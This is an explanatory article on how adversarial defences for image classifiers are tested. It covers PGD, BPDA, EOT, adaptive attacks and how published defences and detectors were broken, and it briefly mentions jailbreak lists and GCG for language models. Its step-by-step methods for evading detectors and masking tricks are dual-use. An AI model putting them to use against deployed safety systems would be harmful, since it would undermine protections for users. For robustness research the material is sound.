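# Adaptive attacks in the evaluation of adversarial defences, and whether a generic attack can replace them

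## What a robustness test measures

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, to make a model get it wrong. In the classic case, changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice make an image classifier mislabel it. Papers from 2013 drew attention to such inputs, and researchers have since proposed many defences, which are changes to a model, its training or the system around it that are meant to help it resist them. To test a defence, researchers attack it and count how often the attack succeeds. For an image classifier, they usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. For a language model, they usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal.

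Either number depends on the attack as much as on the defence. A defence can score well because it is strong or because the attack was poor, and the score alone does not show which. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong, and attributed this largely to the difficulty of testing.

### The threat model

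The threat model sets the rules of a robustness test by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker may change. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of the defence, because without it no experiment could contradict the claim that the defence works. The attacker's goal may be to produce any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

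The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change to an input that the threat model allows under a stated distance measure. The most common measure for images is the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel value. Under this norm, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between two images, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. A claim of robustness applies only to the stated measure and budget, so an attack that goes outside them has not broken the defence.

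These budgets describe real attackers poorly. Someone slipping malware past a detector cares whether the program still runs, and hardly cares how many bytes change. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the budgets make robustness a well-defined quantity, and that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

Attackers differ in how much they know about the system they attack. An attacker with white-box access knows the model, its parameters and how the defence works, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the model's output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study of defences for language models, further separates black-box attackers who see the model's scores for every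 possible class or token from those who see only the final label or text. Researchers mostly test defences under white-box access, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn anew for each input, but the attacker knows the distribution they come from. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

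Robustness tests usually allow the attacker a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues would not count a defence as secure in the cryptographic sense if a GPU cluster could overcome it in 24 hours.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Once the rules are in place, an attack is a search for the worst input they allow. Let $f$ be the classifier, $x$ the original image, $y$ its true label and $L$ a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker wants to solve

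$$\max_{x'} \; L(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

The default loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. A common alternative is the margin loss, the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right one, which is positive exactly when the model errs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this maximisation the inner part of a larger problem, in which the outer part is to choose model parameters that keep the worst-case loss low. Adversarial training, so far the most durable defence, is a way of trying to solve both parts together.

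For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly except in small cases, so attackers climb. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent, though the name has stuck). It starts from a random point in the allowed region and repeats the update

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, returns any point that has left the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. The sign appears because, when the budget limits each pixel separately, the steepest way up is to move every pixel by the full step in whichever direction raises the loss.

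In an invented example of one step, the budget is 8 on the 0–255 scale and the step size is 2. A pixel had the value 100 in the original image, so it may range from 92 to 108, and the random start has put it at 107. The gradient at this pixel is positive, so making it brighter would raise the loss, and the step takes it to 109. That is outside the budget, so the projection sets it back to 108. A neighbouring pixel, also 100 originally and now at 95, has a negative gradient, so the step moves it to 93, which is within the budget. The attack updates all pixels at once, computes a new gradient at the new image, and repeats this for perhaps a hundred or a thousand steps. It can then begin again from another random point, which is called a restart.

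PGD needs useful gradients, but some defences make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) described two ways to repair the attack that have since become standard.

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through a component that has no usable derivative, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. The attacker runs the real component on the forward pass, which computes the model's output, and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Since a cleaning filter returns roughly the image it received, the approximation can simply be a function that returns its input unchanged.

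Expectation over Transformation (EOT) is a way to attack defences that use randomness, such as one that resizes each image by a random amount. The gradient from a single random draw may point in the wrong direction, so at each step the attacker averages the gradients from many draws and moves the input along that average.

### Why a measured value is an upper bound

Mądry and colleagues found encouraging evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum loss. When they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several test images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but granted that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist.

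Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, used a toy case to show how easily gradient ascent can miss an adversarial example. The input is a single number, which the attacker may move left or right within an interval. The margin loss rises towards both ends, but it rises far enough to cause a misclassification only at the left end. An attack that starts in the right half moves to the right end and stops there. Half of all random starts fall in the right half, so an attack with two random starts misses the adversarial example a quarter of the time.

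When an attack finds an image within the budget that the model misclassifies, anyone can check that the model fails on it. If the attack finds none, one may still exist. The attack can therefore undercount the vulnerable inputs but never overcount them, so the robust accuracy it yields is an upper bound on the true value. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss that a given attack achieves the model's "obscurity" to that attack. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack does not find.

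Suppose a defended classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly when it isn't attacked. Attack A fools it on 300 of those 900, which leaves 600 and a robust accuracy of at most 60%. Attack B fools it on 250 of the 900, which gives a bound of 65%. Only 150 images fool the classifier under both attacks, so B succeeds on 100 that A missed. Together the attacks fool it on 400 images, which lowers the bound to 50%. A tester who dropped B because it looked weaker would have reported 60%. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 50%, and a third attack could lower the bound further but not raise it.

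Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as robust only if it survives every attack, though they add that in practice the strongest single attack often gives nearly the same figure as all the attacks combined. The case for combining attacks is stronger when they fail in different ways. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which introduced the AutoAttack ensemble, reports classifiers on which some of its attacks failed badly while at least one always worked well.

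Researchers can measure the gap directly on small networks. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote the question "does any allowed change cause an error?" as linear and whole-number constraints. For every test image, a solver then returns either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. The table compares their exact results with PGD on four networks of the same design, all trained to be robust on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the accuracies are 100% minus the error rates in the paper.

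| Budget ε | Robust accuracy measured with PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 9.76 |

PGD was nearly exact at the smallest budget, but at the largest it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points, on a plain network with no component that should interfere with gradients. These networks had fewer than 5,000 of the on-off units that make the exact calculation hard, and a full test set still took about ten hours on eight processors. For larger models, researchers can sometimes prove a lower bound on robust accuracy by showing that no allowed change can make the model misclassify a certain share of inputs, but this bound is often far below the robust accuracy the model seems to have. Most published figures therefore come from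 attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can work. Diagnostic tests can expose some failed attacks, but an attack that passes them still establishes only an upper bound.

### Static, generic and adaptive attacks

The result of a robustness test therefore depends on how hard the tester searches for adversarial inputs, which varies widely. In a static attack, the tester does no searching and replays a fixed set of inputs, collected beforehand, against the new defence. Nasr and colleagues found this common for language models, where developers reuse published lists of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models (jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to produce what its developers forbid).

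A generic attack computes new inputs for each defence but always follows the same procedure. AutoAttack is the main example for image classifiers. It runs four attacks with the same settings on every model, dataset and distance measure, and keeps the worst result for each image. It is still in common use. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) calls it a popular benchmark and runs it on 1,024 validation images per model. For language models, the counterpart is an algorithm applied as published, such as GCG, which uses gradients to search for a short string of tokens to add to a prompt.

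An adaptive attack is tailored to the defence under test. The attacker studies how the defence works, considers why existing attacks might fail on it, and changes the loss, the gradient computation or the search accordingly. When a person makes these changes, the attack is called handcrafted.

The distinction between generic and adaptive attacks is less clear than the definitions suggest. BPDA and EOT are general techniques, but to use BPDA, someone has to notice that a defence contains a component without a useful derivative and choose a substitute for it. Even plain PGD has settings to choose. Gowal and colleagues offer defaults that work well on common models, but warn that each new case still needs its own tuning. If a program could make such choices, an attack might be adaptive without being designed by hand.

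Researchers disagree about whether an attack must be redesigned for each new defence or one procedure, fixed in advance, can handle the differences between defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences by hand and concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained an attack algorithm on several defences so that testers could run it on new ones without retraining. Both groups accept that defences differ enough to defeat a badly chosen attack.

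Besides saving experts' labour, a fixed procedure lets researchers rank defences on a common scale, which a different handcrafted attack for each defence does not. But the ranking is sound only if the procedure misses about the same share of adversarial examples for every defence. If two defences score 55% and 50% under the same attack, but the attack misses adversarial examples that exist for a tenth of all test images on the first defence and for hardly any on the second, the correct scores are about 45% and 50%, and the second defence is stronger even though it scored lower.

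## The case for designing an attack for each defence

Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr, Anish Athalye and their co-authors argue that a tester cannot learn how strong a defence is without designing an attack for it. They start from Kerckhoffs' principle, that the attacker knows the system, and add that the attacker acts after the defender has committed to a design. In an ordinary machine-learning benchmark, a classifier that beats its predecessors on a fixed set of photographs has made progress, because nobody changes the photographs after seeing the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, argue that such a score is not enough in security, where the tester has to consider how an attacker would react to the defence.

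Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defender has completely specified the defence. If the defender then changes the defence, the tester has to attack again, taking the changes into account. The researchers compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, the data that developers hold back until they have finished tuning a model. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until it survives a particular attack learns little from that result.

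A generic attack is fixed before the defence exists, so the defender responds to the attack rather than the other way round. Defenders can then exploit the attack's blind spots without meaning to. Athalye and colleagues observed that after iterative gradient attacks such as PGD became the standard test, new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. Most of the defences they examined did so only by masking gradients.

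### Three rounds of re-evaluation

The evidence for this position comes mainly from three papers, published in 2017, 2018 and 2020, that attacked other researchers' defences. Carlini co-authored all three.

In 2017 Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers that proposed detecting and rejecting adversarial examples instead of trying to classify them correctly. They tested the ten detection methods in these papers against three kinds of attacker. The first did not know about the detector and attacked only the classifier. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew the detector's type and training procedure, but not its parameters.

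A strong existing gradient attack, used without any knowledge of the detectors, showed that six of the ten were much less effective than their developers believed. Attacks with a loss function written for each detector then defeated all ten. Five of the detectors did not increase how much an attacker had to change an image, three increased it a little, and two increased it only on simple datasets.

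These breaks took very different amounts of design. One detector was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On MNIST it caught 98.5% of the images made by an attacker who did not know about it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm on the classifier with its extra class, and it succeeded every time, with changes only about 10% larger on average. Another detector ran the network many times with random neurons switched off and flagged any image on which the predictions varied. It still caught 60% of the images made with the approach that had worked on earlier detectors. The attack succeeded 98% of the time after Carlini and Wagner replaced the loss function, but it had to change the MNIST images more than for any other method. They called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

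The detectors in the 2017 study were mostly unpublished at the time, so their weakness might have reflected a lack of peer review. Athalye and colleagues addressed that objection in 2018 by examining nine defences from papers accepted at that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They selected defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, which excluded two with provable guarantees and one that claimed only black-box security. They also included a detection method that had not been proposed as a full defence. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking. They broke one of these seven partly and six completely, by which they meant that accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%.

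The partially broken defence was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with a similar one from a generative network before classifying it. It kept 55% accuracy on MNIST under attack. Athalye and colleagues showed that adversarial examples exist even among the images that the generative network can produce, so a perfect version of the defence would leave them unchanged and fail. The real version replaces images imprecisely, which made some of the attacks fail.

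The two defences whose claimed accuracy Athalye and colleagues could not reduce were both forms of adversarial training. At a budget of about 8/255, the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. A variant that needs less computation kept 15% at roughly half that budget.

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. They substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen, in most cases to that of a model without the defence. Before submitting the paper, they contacted the researchers behind each defence. One group did not reply, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

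The table shows how far some of the figures fell. The first four defences come from the 2018 study and the last from the 2020 study.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy before the new attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (a discrete code for pixel values) with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, strongest version | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
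| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (cleans images with a generative model) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest activations in each layer) with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

The developers of random resizing considered a stronger attack that would cover more of the random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT, which averages over such choices, and their attack succeeded on every image. Adding thermometer encoding or k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training made models weaker than adversarial training alone, but a developer relying on the original tests would have concluded that these defences made them stronger.

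### What changed by 2020

Developers claimed that all nine defences in the 2018 study were robust to adaptive white-box attackers, but few had tested that claim with an adaptive attack, so a critic could blame the earlier failures on inadequate testing. Tramèr and colleagues report that the share of defences tested adaptively rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet attacks still broke the defences.

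They trace much of this to copying. Developers commonly took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it on their own without considering what to change. In slides for a talk in August 2020, Tramèr and colleagues name BPDA and EOT as the techniques that developers most often misused this way. An attack designed for one defence becomes generic when someone runs it unchanged on another. The successful attacks in the 2020 study used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the developers had tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the field's problem was its method and that it did not need new techniques.

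The trend in adaptive testing is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The slides give the underlying counts as none of ten, two of seven and nine of thirteen. Nine of thirteen is 69%, which is hard to describe as nearly all. The samples also differ, since the 2017 figure covers only detectors and the 2018 figure covers only the seven defences that relied on gradient masking. The 2018 figure leaves out the two adversarial-training papers, which Athalye and colleagues considered well tested. Adaptive testing probably did become more common, but these counts cannot show how fast it spread across the field. But the argument of Tramèr and colleagues does not depend on the trend. Nine groups of developers tried to tailor an attack to their own defence, which they knew better than anyone, and all nine missed an attack that worked.

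### Whether the choice of defences explains the results

If the attackers had picked defences that looked easy to break, their success would be weak evidence about defences in general. The 2018 study is the least open to this objection, because it examined every defence at one conference that met its stated conditions. The 2017 study used the first papers to appear, so its selection did not depend on which detectors looked weak.

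Tramèr and colleagues relied more on judgement to choose the defences for their 2020 study. In the first version of their abstract, they said they had chosen the thirteen "for illustrative and pedagogical purposes". Each had to have passed review at one of the three conferences and to illustrate a distinct concept. When two defences used the same idea, or seemed likely to fail in the same situations, they kept only one. They later found that some of the thirteen could fail in similar ways, but they reported every defence they had selected and say they did not choose by outcome. The meta-review recommended accepting the paper, although the choice of defences still worried some reviewers.

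They aimed only to find out whether the original tests were adequate, and they say explicitly that the underlying ideas may have merit and that some versions may improve robustness. Anyone who claims such an improvement has to support it with a strong adaptive attack.

Across the three studies, attackers examined 32 defences and weakened 30. The other two were both forms of adversarial training. This is strong evidence that published robustness figures from those years were unreliable, but poor evidence of how often a defence of any kind will fail, because so few of the 32 used adversarial training alone. In a published review, one NeurIPS reviewer made the same complaint about the thirteen defences.

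The selection matters more for the claim about automation. Tramèr and colleagues deliberately avoided defences that would fail in the same way, so their set was likely to need several different attacks. Published defences as a whole are more repetitive, and the team complains in its slides that researchers keep reusing ideas that others have already broken. One attack might therefore work against a much larger share of all published defences than of these thirteen.

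### From "no single strategy" to "cannot be automated"

Tramèr and colleagues write in their abstract that some of their attack strategies generalise, but that "no single strategy would have been sufficient for all defenses". They take this to support their main message, that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need careful tuning to each defence.

The observation supports a narrower conclusion. It says that for every attack strategy $s$ they used, some defence $d$ survives it:

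$$\forall s \;\, \exists d : \; s \text{ fails on } d .$$

To automate adaptive attacks, someone would need a procedure $P$ that examines a defence and returns a strategy that works on it:

$$\exists P \;\, \forall d : \; P(d) \text{ succeeds on } d .$$

A generic attack could work even if no single technique defeats every defence. Suppose there are only two defences, one with a cleaning filter that has no usable derivative and one that resizes images at random. BPDA works only on the first and EOT only on the second. A short program could still attack both by choosing between the techniques. It would use BPDA if any component lacked a usable derivative, and EOT if running the same image through the defence twice gave different outputs.

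Tramèr and colleagues have a good reply to this example. Many developers followed roughly the same rule, using EOT because their defence was random or BPDA because it had a non-differentiable part, and still overestimated their defences. According to the slides, testers should use BPDA only as a last resort, and EOT only once they have an attack that works when the random choices are held fixed. The rule can also miss cases where one of these techniques would help. k-Winners-Take-All contains no randomness, so the program would not have chosen EOT for it, yet Tramèr and colleagues broke it by averaging over many slightly altered copies of each image, much as EOT averages over random draws. They saw that the defence made the model's output jump erratically and that averaging would smooth out the jumps. A program would need a way to detect this too.

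A program would not have to get the diagnosis right the first time, though, because a successful adversarial example is easy to check and a wrong choice of strategy wastes only computing time. It could try averaging on every defence, random or not, and keep whatever works. This is much easier than choosing the correct attack in advance. But the list of things to try has no obvious end, especially for loss functions, which an attacker can build from any part of a defence.

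Taken literally, "cannot be automated" is false. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. A program that tried every combination would find every adversarial example for any defence without randomness, using no information about how the defence worked. There are about $10^{3780}$ combinations, so nobody can run it. The claim therefore has to be about attacks that are practical to run, and experiments are needed to determine whether a practical program can replace the expert. The 2020 study showed that experts could design thirteen attacks by hand, but it did not try to build such a program, so it leaves open how much of the work needed an expert.

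Two of the NeurIPS reviewers raised this point before publication. One asked whether the authors could turn the failure modes they had found into several automated strategies. The other noted that better PGD settings, which an automatic method ought to find, broke many of the thirteen defences, and asked how many needed a careful adaptive attack. Both mentioned AutoAttack, which had just appeared. After the authors replied, the first reviewer accepted that the handcrafted attacks did better than AutoAttack in many cases. That is evidence against relying on one fixed ensemble, but it does not rule out a program that changes its attack after examining the defence.

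The security principle at the start of the argument requires an attacker who knows the defence and moves after the defender, but the attacker need not be human. A program that receives the finished code of a defence and builds an attack from it meets both conditions. A program that always draws on the same published list of strategies meets them only partly, because developers can test against the list and keep changing their design until nothing on it works. This can happen without dishonesty, because discarding the versions that fail a known test and publishing the one that passes has the same effect. To meet the conditions fully, the program would have to invent strategies that are not on the list, or someone would have to keep extending it.

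Past evaluations also give a practical reason to want automation, because the attacks on each defence are mostly designed by its developers, who hope it will survive. In their slides, Tramèr and colleagues ask developers whether they would still choose a non-adaptive attack if someone offered them a million dollars to break their own defence. They also call for more independent re-evaluations, but these have been rare, and by August 2020 they knew of only about 40 publicly broken white-box defences. An automatic attack would help if it found adversarial examples that the developers' own attacks had missed, even if it was less effective than an attack designed by Carlini or Tramèr. The 2020 study suggests that developers' attacks often missed a great many such examples.

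## How a handcrafted attack is built and what it costs

Papers that break a defence usually present only the attack that worked. Tramèr and colleagues thought developers might keep copying old attacks partly because readers never saw how anyone had found them. For each of the thirteen defences they studied, they therefore recorded what they suspected, what they tried and what failed, in the order it happened.

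### From reading the paper to a working attack

They began each case by reading the paper for reasons why its test might have missed adversarial examples. Sometimes the published numbers were suspicious. One defence combined several networks, each trained on a different two-way grouping of the classes, and its developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with this budget can turn every image into the same flat grey. No classifier should then do better than guessing, so the developers' attack must have missed adversarial examples.

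Next they read the code, which was available for every defence. This defence passed each network's output through a sigmoid, a logarithm and a softmax, and the attack then took a second logarithm. The chain is numerically unstable, and they suspected that it spoiled the gradients. They removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, replaced the cross-entropy with the margin loss, and ran PGD again. At a budget of about 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 57% to below 20%. It fell below 5% when they targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn, ran each attack from five random starts, and kept any adversarial example that appeared along the way, even if later steps lost it.

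Most of the other cases followed the same cycle. The attackers wrote a loss that gradient ascent had a chance of maximising, chose an optimisation method, and used any failures to revise the loss or the method. They often learned more from what the defence's code did than from the paper's explanation of why the defence should work. One defence paper contained many proofs, but at test time its classifier compared the image's internal representation with one fixed point per class and chose the nearest. The attackers needed only that rule to design the attack.

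### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues advise testers above all to keep the attack simple. They kept their own attacks as close as possible to plain gradient ascent on a suitable loss, and added complexity only after something simpler had failed. When a simple attack fails, there are few possible causes to check, but if an attack that combines four losses fails, the fault could be in any of the losses, their relative weights or the code.

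They also list six themes that recurred across the defences. The table pairs each one with a defence from their study.

| Advice | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence, including any step that processes the image first | Compresses each image before classifying it | The attacker had to change a median of 14.8 pixels, against about 15 with no defence |
| Find the parts that matter and attack those | Adds up four scores for each class | Attacking one of the four cut accuracy below 5% |
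| Choose an objective that makes the attack easier | Picks the class whose fixed point is nearest | Attacking the distances directly cut accuracy from 24% to under 0.5% |
| Make sure the loss is consistent | Uses one detector network per class | Accuracy fell from 55% to 37% |
| Try different ways of optimising the loss | Trains several networks to disagree in their errors | Accuracy fell from 48% to 0% |
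| When adding adversarial training, train on a strong attack | Deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image (ME-Net) | Accuracy was 32%, against over 40% with adversarial training alone |

Changing the objective often meant choosing a target. A good loss for "make the model answer *dog*" can be easier to write than one for "make the model answer anything but *cat*", so the attacker runs one attack for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The attacker can also build a feature adversary by picking an ordinary image from another class and altering the original image until the network's internal values match those of the chosen one. This is particularly useful against detectors, because anything a detector computes from the matched values will look ordinary too.

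The attack on the networks trained to disagree shows how much can depend on ordinary settings such as step size and the number of steps. The defence's developers had run PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, and increasing the number of steps to 250 cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image brought accuracy down to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times on the remaining images cut it to 0%. None of these changes required any insight into why the defence was supposed to work.

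### Consistent losses

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. An attack that uses an inconsistent loss can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because the input with the highest loss may not be an adversarial example.

Their clearest case is Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, which trains a detector network for each class. One version of the defence gives the class whose detector has the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is below a threshold. The developers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes,

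$$L(x', y) = \max_{i \ne y} h_i(x'),$$

where $h_i(x')$ is the score from the detector for class $i$.

In an invented example, the original image shows a cat, the rejection threshold is 2, and the budget allows only two altered images, A and B. Image A scores 9 for cat, 7 for dog and 1 for fox. Image B scores 3 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for fox. The loss is 7 for A and 4 for B, so a perfect optimiser returns A. But the model still labels A a cat, so the attack fails, even though the model would have accepted B as a dog. More steps or restarts can't help, because they only make the attack more likely to find A.

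Tramèr and colleagues replaced this with a loss aimed at one wrong class $t$ at a time. The attack maximises $h_t(x') - \max_{i \ne t} h_i(x')$ until the target scores highest by a small margin, then maximises $h_t(x')$ alone so that the defence doesn't reject the image. With dog as the target, the difference is −2 for A and +1 for B, so the new loss ranks B above A. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the new loss cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

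A second version of the defence uses a separate classifier to choose a class, then checks only the detector for that class. The developers' attack raised the score of whichever wrong class's detector scored highest, even when the defence would never check that detector, which wasted part of the attack's budget. Correcting this cut the defence's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

An attack can succeed even with an inconsistent loss. One defence took a majority vote of three networks, and Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of their class probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because two networks can outvote the third however confident it is. But it was quick to try, and it cut accuracy to 1.5%. If the attack had failed, they would have learned little about the defence, because the loss might have caused the failure.

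### k-Winners-Take-All

Each layer of a neural network usually passes its outputs through an activation function, such as ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced it with a function that keeps only the $k$ largest values in the layer:

$$\phi_k(\mathbf{y})_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest values in } \mathbf{y}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

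Suppose a layer outputs 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50, and $k$ is 1. The function passes on 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the second value to 2.01, the function passes on 0, 2.01 and 0, which is a completely different signal. The gradient does not reflect this jump. Most defences that mask gradients do so by accident, but Xiao and colleagues designed theirs to do it. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because this went against the common view that gradient masking is a basic flaw.

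In the strongest version, each layer kept a tenth of its values. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, Xiao and colleagues reported 13.1% accuracy with ordinary training and 50.0% with adversarial training. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), an independent study of recent defences, lists PGD, the closely related MIM, and the Carlini–Wagner attack among their tests. The attacks ran for only 20 to 40 steps, with no restarts. Xiao and colleagues also made adversarial examples on a separately trained copy of the network and tried them on the original, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues disagreed, because two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if their training starts from different random values. Even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such a test can hardly refute a claim of 50% accuracy.

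Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated without a steady trend, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the gap between the correct class's score and the next highest score as they moved the image a very short distance in a random direction. The plot showed nearly flat stretches with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes only the stretch on which it is computed, so the gradients PGD used contained no information about where the jumps led.

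To smooth out the loss, the attack estimated its slope at each step from 20,000 copies of the image, each altered by random noise with a standard deviation equal to the perturbation budget. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy was 0% with ordinary training and 0.16% with adversarial training.

The paper is unclear about how the estimate worked. Its printed formula averages the gradients at the altered copies, and *Beware the Black-Box* describes the attack that way. But the text around the formula proposes a black-box attack that compares the model's outputs at different points and needs no gradients. The two methods can give very different results on a function with jumps. On a staircase, for example, the gradient is zero on every step, so the average is zero too, but comparing heights at different points shows which way the stairs go up. The black-box method therefore fits the diagnosis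 better.

The PGD code and the methods of estimating slopes were standard, and only the diagnosis of the jumps was specific to this defence.

### The Odds are Odd

This defence, published in 2019, is a statistical test for adversarial examples. It assumes that random noise changes a network's scores much more on an adversarial example than on an ordinary image. Let $z(x)_i$ be the score for class $i$ and $y$ the class that the network predicts. For every other class $i$, the defence computes

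$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \big(z(x)_y - z(x)_i\big) - \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_y - z(x+\delta)_i\big],$$

where $\delta$ is random noise and $\mathbb{E}_\delta$ is the average over many draws of it. The first bracket is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ on the image itself, and the second term is its average lead once noise is added. The result is the amount of the lead that noise removes, and the defence rejects the image if this exceeds a threshold for any class.

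The developers reported that the test caught 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They had tried PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, and PGD combined with EOT. Tramèr and colleagues saw no obvious warning signs in these results. They split the formula into its two parts to see how each attack affected each part. The table illustrates what they found, using invented numbers and a threshold of 5.

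| Image | Lead | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 10 | 9 | 1 | No |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 30 | 10 | Yes |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.1 | −12 | 12.1 | Yes |

PGD raises the wrong class's lead over the other classes as far as it can, so the lead is abnormally large and noise removes much of it. EOT makes the lead more resistant to noise but leaves it abnormally large. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error, so its images lie just past the boundary and noise moves them back to the right class. A successful attack has to produce a wrong answer that is about as confident and as resistant to noise as the answer for an ordinary image.

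Tramèr and colleagues got this by copying an ordinary image. They picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2 ,$$

the squared distance between the two images' lists of scores. The attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence caught only 17% of the images. A more expensive version with ten sources of noise caught only 10%, because it had to loosen each check to avoid rejecting more clean images. They then applied EOT to the matching objective, and the defence caught none.

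PGD, EOT and matching another image's internal values were all published techniques, and the developers had used two of the three. But they applied EOT to an objective that produced abnormal confidence, so the attack failed even though it averaged over the noise. Matching scores also worked on other defences in the study. Tramèr and colleagues expect it to work poorly on adversarially trained classifiers, because it is hard to make their scores match those of another class within a small perturbation budget.

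### Turning a Weakness into a Strength

The third defence, also from 2019, detects adversarial examples with two checks that seem to conflict. The noise check adds random noise $\delta$ to the image and rejects it if the class probabilities change too much, that is, if

$$\|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_1 > \tau_1 .$$

The step check runs a gradient attack on the image and rejects the image if the attack needs more than $\tau_2$ steps to change the model's answer. An image close to the boundary between two classes tends to fail the noise check, and one far inside a class tends to fail the step check. Ordinary images usually pass both, because random noise doesn't change the model's answer but a gradient attack can change it in a few steps.

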